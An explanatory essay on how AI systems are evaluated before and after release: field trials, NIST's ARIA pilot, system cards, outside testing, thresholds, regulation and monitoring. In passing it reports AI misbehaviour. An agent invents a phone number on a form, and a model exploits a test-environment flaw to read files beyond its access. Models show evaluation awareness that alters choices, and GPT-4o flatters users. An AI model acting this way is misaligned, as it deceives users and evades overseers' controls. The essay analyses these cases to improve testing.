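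If scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 moves them to about the 36th.

How much students used the tutor probably explains part of the difference between the results in Sierra Leone and Tennessee. If one student in ten uses a tutor that raises their score by 0.26, the average over all students rises by only 0.026. A school deciding whether to buy a tutor needs this average, but it understates how much the tutor can help a student who uses it.

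But low use can't explain a negative effect. At the university, access must have made some students do worse. They may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, but final grades alone can't confirm this. Grades also depend on how an instructor marks, so they measure something different from the test scores in Sierra Leone.

The teachers' role seems the most important difference, but the trials also differed in the students' ages, the country and the product. Researchers could isolate the effect of the teachers' role by giving every school the same tutor and randomly choosing the schools where teachers lead its use. Until someone runs that trial, a vendor can't fairly cite the Sierra Leone result as evidence for a tutor that students will use on their own.

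### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's 2024 profile recommended field testing, and its program for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines this with two other methods to test the same applications. Five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025). Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: answer questions about a TV series without giving away the plot, plan meals around someone's diet, or plan a trip.

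NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) gives each method a different purpose:

1. Model testing is meant to confirm claimed capabilities. It used a script of three prompts about TV, eight about meals and five about travel.
2. Red teaming is a stress test. The testers tried to obtain spoilers, forbidden ingredients or false travel information, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.
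3. Field testing is for finding out how people use an application normally. Testers pursued goals of their own, such as planning a meal they might cook, and continued until they felt they had what they needed.

There were 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, according to Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*. They filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators judged the conversations. NIST (2025) converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published these examples:

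| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scripted test made the trip planner and the TV guide look better than they did in the field, and made the meal planner look much worse. To explain the meal planner's result, Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, that the model may perform badly on single scripted prompts, or that the script may not resemble what people ask.

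NIST's detailed scores count against the first explanation. Annotators answered five questions about both sets of conversations, and their scores averaged 6.3 for model testing and 2.8 for field testing. So the conversations themselves evidently differed, even if the testers also missed things.

All these numbers are rough. They come from small samples and have no margins of error, and NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task. Annotators also found the judgments difficult. In one set of 741 judgments about whether an application had broken the rules of its task, they could not decide 111 times. ARIA is not a certification program, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes, so a vendor can't cite participation as proof that a product works. Still, the pilot suggests that a short script is a poor substitute for field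 testing, since the script's results were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

Field tests are also harder to train for than benchmarks. *Reality Check* (2025) points out that developers can't easily anticipate the varied prompts of thousands of testers, so leaked questions are less likely to inflate the results. A field test with 19 people also has this advantage, but it is too small to give a precise success rate.

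### Open-world evaluations

An evaluator may not need a success rate to test a claim that a model *can* do something. Kapoor and colleagues recommend "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People may step in when something unrelated to the ability being tested blocks the agent, and the evaluators read the logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

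In their first experiment, the researchers had an agent develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were mainly interested in the paperwork, such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with the agent software OpenClaw and did two dry runs, stopping before submission. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app and submit it. Apple approved it ten days later.

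People had to help the agent five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of these interventions. The agent caused the fifth by losing track of where to find its login details. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which the agent spent only $25 on developing and submitting the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

The logs showed problems that a pass mark would have hidden. When filling in the phone number on Apple's form, the agent made one up instead of asking for one. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and Apple approved the app anyway. So the experiment supports the claim that an agent can get a simple app into the store with a little help, but not that it can produce a polished one or do the whole job alone.

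Testing in real use suits claims that a model can do something, because evaluators can spend much more time and money on each attempt than they could on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. In one experiment, Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, for about $20,000. Repeating the experiment often enough to estimate a success rate would be very expensive.

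Open-world evaluations include too few attempts to show that an agent usually succeeds at a task or is better than another agent. Two agents' results may differ because of luck, because one received more help, or because the second could find an account of the first attempt online. Usually only the people who ran the experiment have described it, so readers also have to trust their judgment about which interventions were unavoidable.

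Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to:

- state which ability they are testing and what a success would show
- record when, why and how people stepped in
- analyze the logs and publish them
- monitor the agent during the run
- do dry runs first
- report the cost.

The compiler example shows why the first of these matters. Enthusiasts and critics could both be right, because they were judging different claims. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

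### Whether trials are too slow

Critics can fairly object that the models tested in field trials are obsolete by the time the results appear. Nature Medicine published the medical trial almost 16 months after the last participant finished. METR's estimates for software developers went from a slowdown to a probable speedup within about a year, so someone relying on the older trial could have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

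Part of the delay comes from publication. The medical trial collected its data in less than eight weeks, and the payments to the people in the final sample came to about £2,900. The researchers submitted the paper in May 2025, and the journal published it nine months later. A company can run a similar trial on the version it plans to sell and publish the results itself. It would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in right decisions from 43% to 53%. Trials of tutors or paid work take longer, since students need time to learn and professionals are expensive.

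An old trial can also identify problems to look for in a new model. People will probably still leave out important symptoms, but a newer model may be better at asking about them, so evaluators should measure how often it does rather than assume the old failure rate still applies. They could also use a trial to validate a cheaper test. If simulated patients gave the same results as real people, evaluators could run the simulation on every new model. The 2024 simulation did not give the same results, and a better one would have to do so before anyone relied on it.

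The objection is strongest when someone uses an old trial to judge how well a current product works. But it gives a vendor no reason to assume that the gap has closed, and neither does a higher benchmark score. In the medical trial, the models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own, so better medical knowledge could have added very little.

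## Testing before release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before knowing how customers will use it. It bases the decision on benchmarks, expert judgment and some outside testing. It usually publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

### The sequence at a large developer

| Stage | What is under test | Who tests | What the result can change |
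|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Snapshots, which are saved copies of the unfinished model | The developer's staff, mostly with automated benchmarks | The rest of the training, and how soon work on safeguards starts |
| Near-final versions | Dangerous abilities and misbehavior, often in a "helpful-only" version without safeguards | Staff, hired experts and outside evaluators | Which safeguards the model needs |
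| Before internal use | Whether the model might misbehave with access to the company's own systems | The developer's staff | Whether employees may use it, and under what monitoring |
| Release decision | The release candidate, together with all the earlier results | The company's leaders | Whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards |

Testing several snapshots gives a developer some warning. If the score on a dangerous task has risen from 20% to 35% to 50% over three snapshots, the developer can prepare safeguards before the final version reaches the threshold.

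Some developers check a model before using it internally because an agent can do harm inside a company before any customer has seen it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment.

A company can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in OpenAI's framework, and the company released it broadly with stronger protections (OpenAI, 2026).

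### One system card from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone and blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The table shows the evidence for the card's main claims.

| Claim about the model | Main evidence | Anthropic's conclusion |
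|---|---|---|
| It can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon (CB-1) | Benchmarks and comparison with earlier models | Possibly, so Anthropic treats it as able to |
| It can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2) | Expert judgment | No, with some uncertainty |
| It can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress | Staff experience, internal measures, a capability index and an outside test | No |
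| It can run a covert influence campaign at a level that counts as high risk | One automated test with simulated targets | Inconclusive |
| It has the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model Anthropic has released | Benchmarks | Yes |
| It beats its predecessors at coding, science and office work | Benchmarks, some of them run by others | Yes, on most tests |

For CB-1, Anthropic compares the model's scores with set thresholds. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the threshold was 0.80. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while experts had averaged 0.221. It scored low on a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, but Anthropic doubts the grader and plans to drop the test.

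Benchmarks alone might have suggested that the model had also reached CB-2. On a task of predicting and designing RNA sequences, it scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people on both of the original measures, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best person's score. Anthropic considers such results necessary but not sufficient for that conclusion, and relied on what experts said after working with the model.

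The experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers complained that it rarely had new ideas, made overly optimistic plans and presented guesses as figures.

Another exercise is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Biologists paired with language-model experts had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. This is some evidence that the model can substitute for expertise, but it is weak because there were only five teams.

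The experts also generally used an earlier, helpful-only version. Anthropic suspects that this version had the same weaknesses as the final model, but more severely, so the final model may be somewhat more capable than the experts thought. One passage in the card states that all the risk evaluations were run on the final snapshot, but a later one states that several scores came from the earlier version.

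For AI research, Anthropic didn't run its old automated tests. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them, so a high score no longer ruled anything out. The company relied mainly on its staff, who had used the model every day and found it far from able to replace them, especially the senior ones. This is relevant evidence, but outsiders can't check it. The card includes no specific examples, and Anthropic redacted many of its internal measures of research speed from the public risk report.

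The influence test had a similar problem. The helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. But the company called the result inconclusive because models were already scoring near the top of the scale and the test used simulated people.

### What outside testers get to see

How much an outside evaluator can conclude depends on the access the developer provides:

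- With the ordinary interface, evaluators can count successes, but they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.
- With the model's written reasoning, they can look for shortcuts and signs that it recognizes the test.
- With a helpful-only version, they can measure abilities that the safeguards would hide.
- With logs and internal information, they can check the developer's own tests and find out how its staff use the model.

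METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1, including the model's reasoning, for ten business days. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR received no payment. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final text.

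An outside test like this is not fully independent, because many of the facts came from the company under review. It may also address a different question from the one the developer is deciding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that external testing was consistent with its finding on AI research. But METR (2026), which tested that model on five tasks, says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

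Even with good access, testers can't find a model's limits if the tests are too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and focused on the wrong measures of success.

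Government institutes don't depend on developers for money. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections for tests by CAISI, the UK's AISI and the company Irregular, so readers can see who tested what. Outside results are most useful when they come from different tests and readers can compare them with the developer's own. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that AISI found Opus 5 modestly worse than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. In Anthropic's tests of exploiting software flaws, Opus 5 was also close behind Mythos 5 after two hours and further behind after six.

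### When the developer's figures and the outside figures differ

CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. But it usually has to wait until they are released, so its results can't affect the decision to release them. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on July 8.

The clearest disagreement is over DeepSeek V4. According to DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. NIST reports that in CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. A buyer who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have thought the model was about six months closer to the frontier than it was in CAISI's tests.

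DeepSeek may have chosen flattering benchmarks or trained on material close to them, or CAISI may have used settings that didn't suit the model. The comparison doesn't show which. CAISI is also part of the US government, which wants American companies to stay ahead, and outsiders can't inspect its private questions. But some of its findings favor Chinese models. It found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model overall when it was released.

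Outside evaluators can make such results easier to interpret by stating the test conditions. When CAISI tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on a simulated 32-step attack, it gave the model ten attempts and a limit of 100 million tokens. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5.

### What a release threshold needs

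A threshold needs a rule that the developer fixes before seeing the results, because otherwise the developer can explain away any score. Anthropic's mark of 0.80 for the virology tasks is such a rule, but no stated combination of scores leads to a finding of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about the November card for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The complaint is fair because, although expert judgment can't become a formula, Anthropic could commit in advance to act if, say, two experts gave a score of 4.

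Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a rule, such as when a test has become too easy. Anthropic's August risk report has sections on its updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Publishing the old and new thresholds together lets readers check whether one changed just as a model approached it.

The rule also needs a safety margin, because testers may not bring out everything a model can do. Suppose a developer wants to restrict any model that can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and believes its testers achieve at least 80% of a model's best success rate. A model that can do 60% of them might then score only 48%. With 200 tasks, chance could lower the score by another 7 points, so the developer should restrict any model that scores 41% or more. The 80% is a guess, and in experiments with deliberately hidden abilities, the share that testers recovered varied widely.

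A dispute over Mythos 5.2 shows why the margin around an estimate matters when a test uses a threshold. Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR first assessed the model using the interface and some company information, and found it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR (2026) dates that assessment to September 23. METR later assessed the whole company with much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

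Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagrees. The best estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold of 2, but almost any safety margin would have triggered the rule. Anthropic could reply that faster research doesn't always mean equally fast progress, or that the effect has to last. The threshold leaves both points open, so it isn't precise enough to settle the case it was written for.

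Tests of behavior need a margin for evaluation awareness too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs of awareness affecting a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction, so nobody can say how large the margin should be.

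Finally, the developer needs a plan for inconclusive results. It can run a better test, delay the release, limit access, or assume the model has the ability. Anthropic chose the last option for CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards. If an inconclusive result has no consequence, it works like a pass, and the developer has little reason to replace a weak test.

### False alarms and misses

A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also restricts more of the safe ones. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions over several years, and 20 of them have a dangerous ability. The safe versions score 40% on average and the dangerous ones 60%. Within each group, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points.

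| Score that raises the alarm | Dangerous versions missed, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 13 |
| 40% | Fewer than 1 | 40 |

Which of these three thresholds is best depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is twice as bad, the best threshold is 50%. If it is fifty times as bad, the best threshold is 40%, even though half the safe versions then cause false alarms.

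False alarms do less harm if the first alarm leads to further testing instead of a ban. At a threshold of 40%, experts would have to examine about 60 of the 100 versions. A more accurate test would miss fewer dangerous versions and raise fewer false alarms. If the standard deviation were 5 points, a threshold of 50% would miss fewer than one dangerous version and restrict about two safe ones.

### What the rules require

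Most current rules require developers to publish or document their testing, and leave the choice of tests to them.

- **European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter asks for internal validity (the result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method), external validity, and reproducibility (the same data, code and conditions give consistent results). It also asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator is available.
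- **United States, voluntary.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors.
- **California.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to involve any.
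- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
- **Illinois.** SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

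An audit isn't necessarily a capability test. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures without ever running the model.

### Whether outside testing should be compulsory

Under a voluntary system, the developer chooses who tests a model, for how long and with what access. A company that expects a bad result can exclude the evaluator. DeepSeek's figures show how far a developer's account can differ from an outsider's. Outside testers also notice things that developers miss. One tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

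Cost is a serious objection for small developers, but a weak one for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Ten days of access and a small team of evaluators cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Expert studies in biology cost more, so a regulator could require them only for models that are clearly more capable than the last.

Delay is a bigger concern. Anthropic published system cards on September 1 and September 22, 2026, and another in November. A compulsory two-month test of every version would have delayed all three, and could have kept both new abilities and improved safeguards from users. Short tests of each model would do less harm, combined with a regular, deeper assessment of the company like the one METR carried out in the fall.

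Companies also have reasons for secrecy. Details of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and logs may contain customers' data or trade secrets. These reasons justify limiting what evaluators publish, but not what they see. For example, an evaluator who saw the measures Anthropic redacted could publish a conclusion about them without revealing the numbers.

Independence is the hardest problem to solve because each way of arranging a test creates a conflict of interest. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for these tests but needs its cooperation. An auditor that the company hires could lose its contract, and a government institute may have political reasons to favor its own country's firms. A law could reduce all three conflicts by guaranteeing evaluators access, letting them publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, and having someone other than the developer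 choose them.

With those protections, the case for compulsory testing of the largest developers is stronger than the case against it. Testing would still give limited assurance at first, because the law could take effect before good tests are ready. METR, for example, wrote in June that it would need more hard tasks to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities through testing alone.

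## Testing after release

Even a thorough test before release describes one version of a system under conditions that the testers chose. Either can change the next day, often without an announcement. Suppose a vendor has improved its tax assistant, and the new version answered 90% of customers' questions correctly before release. That claim can stop being true in several ways:

- The developer updates the underlying model, or the vendor switches to a cheaper one.
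- The same model runs on different servers or with a faulty setting.
- The vendor fine-tunes the model to write friendlier answers, and it gets worse at arithmetic.
- The vendor adds web search, and the assistant starts repeating errors from tax forums.
- Customers start asking different questions.
- The right answers change because Congress has altered a deduction.

A change in the questions customers ask can noticeably lower an assistant's score, even if the product stays the same. An assistant that answers 95% of simple questions and 70% of hard ones correctly scores 90% when 20% of the questions are hard. If the share of hard questions rises to 32%, its score falls to 87%.

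### What NIST found out about monitoring

In its 2024 profile, NIST tells organizations to monitor their systems but doesn't explain how. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six categories. The last column gives examples for the tax assistant.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
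|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of right answers |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Failed requests and slow replies |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether customers understand the answers |
| Security | Weaknesses to attack and misuse | Attempts to extract another customer's data |
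| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Whether it stores tax records lawfully |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether thousands of customers overpay in the same way |

The evidence comes from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and from 87 papers. The workshops drew 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people from the NIST AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, working from notes because NIST did not record the meetings. This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't show which monitoring methods work. The search for papers ended in June 2025, so the papers predate today's agents.

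Rao and colleagues found that the field has no trusted standards for monitoring methods. Participants wanted a baseline for each system and a "deviation threshold" that would trigger a review, but had no agreed way to set either. Live outputs seldom come with a correct answer for comparison, and experts' labels are often late or expensive. Gradual changes in performance, known as drift, are hard to detect. Detailed monitoring can also expose users' private information.

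Nobody had settled how often to monitor, what should trigger a new evaluation, or when to stop. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report doesn't answer these questions, so each organization has to answer them for its own product.

### A monitoring procedure

For the tax assistant, six steps would cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Fix a set of repeat tests. These are private questions with checked answers, which the vendor runs on a schedule and after every change. If a question turns out to be faulty, the vendor corrects it, reruns it and gives the test a new version number. Epoch AI did this in January 2026 after finding an error in a FrontierMath problem. It reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10% and adjusted their scores.
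2. Pin the versions. The vendor uses a dated model version that the developer has promised not to change, and records the prompt, tools and default settings. It pins the automated grader too, because a new grading model can move the score by itself.
3. Sample real traffic at random. Software removes names and account numbers before anyone reads a conversation, and only a few people have access. The vendor keeps the type of question, the software version and the server, which help to locate a fault.
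4. Grade the sample with the same rubric as before release, and check the grader against human marks on live answers.
5. Compare the results with written predictions from before release. These should cover the mix of questions as well as the success rate.
6. Define in advance what triggers a full re-test. Reasonable triggers are a new model, a change in tax law, a live score below a set level, or a new kind of question that exceeds 5% of traffic. For a small change to the prompt, the repeat tests may be enough.

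Customer feedback can't replace the random sample. A workshop participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. If 2% of satisfied customers and 20% of dissatisfied ones respond, a product that satisfies 90% of its customers will seem from the survey to satisfy only 47%. Complaints are still useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for.

The repeat tests and the live sample are more informative together than separately:

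| Repeat tests | Live sample | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model, prompt or settings have got worse |
| Same | Worse | Customers ask harder questions, the right answers have changed, or a fault affects only the live servers |
| Worse | Same | The test setup or its grader has changed, or the fault affects questions that customers rarely ask |

### How many answers it takes to notice a drop

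Suppose the assistant's true success rate falls from 90% to 87%. If the vendor knows the 90% exactly, the number of graded answers it needs is

n = (1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.87 × 0.13))² / 0.03² ≈ 840

With 840 answers, the vendor should raise the alarm if fewer than 88% are right. This rule detects the drop 80% of the time and raises an alarm 2.5% of the time when nothing has changed.

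In practice, the 90% is also an estimate. If it comes from a sample the same size as the new one, each sample needs about 1,770 answers. Grading errors also raise the number of answers needed. If a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the measured drop shrinks from 3 points to 2.55, so even with an exact baseline the vendor would need about 1,470 answers instead of 840.

A vendor that grades 100 answers a week takes more than eight weeks to collect 840. One week's answers would reveal the drop less than a fifth of the time. Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If each weekly check uses a separate sample and has a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 73%. It therefore makes sense to respond to a first alarm by grading more answers, and to start a full re-test only if the drop persists.

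Repeat tests need fewer answers because the old and new versions answer the same questions. If the two versions disagree on 6% of the questions, about 520 questions are enough to detect a 3-percentage-point drop. But repeat tests can't detect a change in what customers ask.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Larger samples don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

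OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Its results on OpenAI's standard test sets generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts.

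By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It initially attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One of these changes used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and such ratings can favor agreeable answers.

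The A/B test probably measured correctly whether people liked the new version. Flattery is a fault that people may enjoy, so a trial with ten times as many users could have given the same result. OpenAI also noted that people were using ChatGPT for personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made sycophancy more dangerous.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavior problems block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

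### The faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In the summer of 2025, Claude got worse for some users although Anthropic had not changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the trouble to three faults in the infrastructure:

- From August 5, Anthropic's routing software sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long ones. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
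- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- An update that Anthropic deployed at about the same time exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The system sometimes discarded the most probable next token.

Pinning the model version would not have protected customers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

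Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

An overall success rate is a poor way to find a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, a 90% success rate would have fallen only to about 89.3%, and detecting that drop takes roughly 14,000 graded answers. Comparing the servers would have taken far fewer. If the wrong servers answered 70% of requests correctly and the others 90%, about 60 graded answers from each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.

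Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters and began work on tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

### The same model in a worse product

Similar complaints began in March 2026. This time, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed them to the software around the model. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it faster. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On April 16, it instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer.

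The API, which programmers use to access the models directly, was unaffected. Someone who tested the model there would have found nothing wrong, even though Claude Code customers were getting worse results from the same model.

Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the word limits. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader evaluations while removing lines from the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Staff had also been using a build of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the deleted reasoning harder to reproduce.

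Anthropic reversed all three changes by April 20. It now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt, and to have more staff use the public version. It also promises to give longer trials and gradual rollouts to any change that could make the model less capable.

The continuous evaluations Anthropic promised in 2025 did not prevent this. They were a response to faults in how the model was served, but two of the three changes in 2026 were deliberate product decisions. In both years, users complained before the company's evaluations showed a problem.

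All three accounts come from the companies themselves. They are fairly credible because the companies admit embarrassing mistakes, but outsiders can't check every statement, such as Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of high demand. A customer who runs a fixed set of questions every week would have independent evidence.

### Why "cannot" claims expire fastest

A claim that AI can't do something also covers models that nobody has built yet, so one success by any of them refutes it, whereas a claim that one particular model can't do it may stay true for as long as that model exists.

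FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, shows how quickly this can happen. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems, typically by condensing a few weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI once wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The table combines scores from two Epoch AI pages, *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 量子位, also known as QbitAI.

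| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The prediction that this would take decades proved wrong within 14 months.

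Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the group corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026, leaving 43. These changes can't explain most of the rise in scores. At launch, all the models together had solved three problems. Even if they should also have been credited with all 12 corrected problems, their combined score would have been 15 out of 43, or 35%.

OpenAI's access to some of the problems doesn't explain the high scores either. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch AI had held back. Claude Fable 5, which comes from a different company, reached 90.2%.

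*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, shows how to state the limits of AI models more carefully. They gave five models a budget of $300 per problem, with no human help, to solve 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. This supports a claim about those five models at that budget and date, but it doesn't show what a newer model or a larger budget would achieve.

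### Putting a date on every claim

Anyone who publishes a capability claim should date it, set a deadline for retesting it, and state what would prompt an earlier test. For the tax assistant, the claim might read: "In March, version 3.2 correctly answered 90% of a random sample of customers' questions. We will repeat the test by June 30, or earlier if we change the model or the tax rules change." A vendor that misses the deadline can still report the March result but should stop advertising it as the product's current performance.

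The events that should reopen a claim depend on its kind:

| Claim | What should reopen it |
|---|---|
| It can | Evidence that the grader was wrong or that the success relied on hidden help |
| It usually does | A change to the model, prompt, tools or settings, a shift in what users ask, or a live score below the alarm level |
| It is better than X | A new version of either system, or evidence that one of them had unsuitable settings |
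| It cannot | A verified success, a new model that the claim covers, a better scaffold, or a much larger budget |

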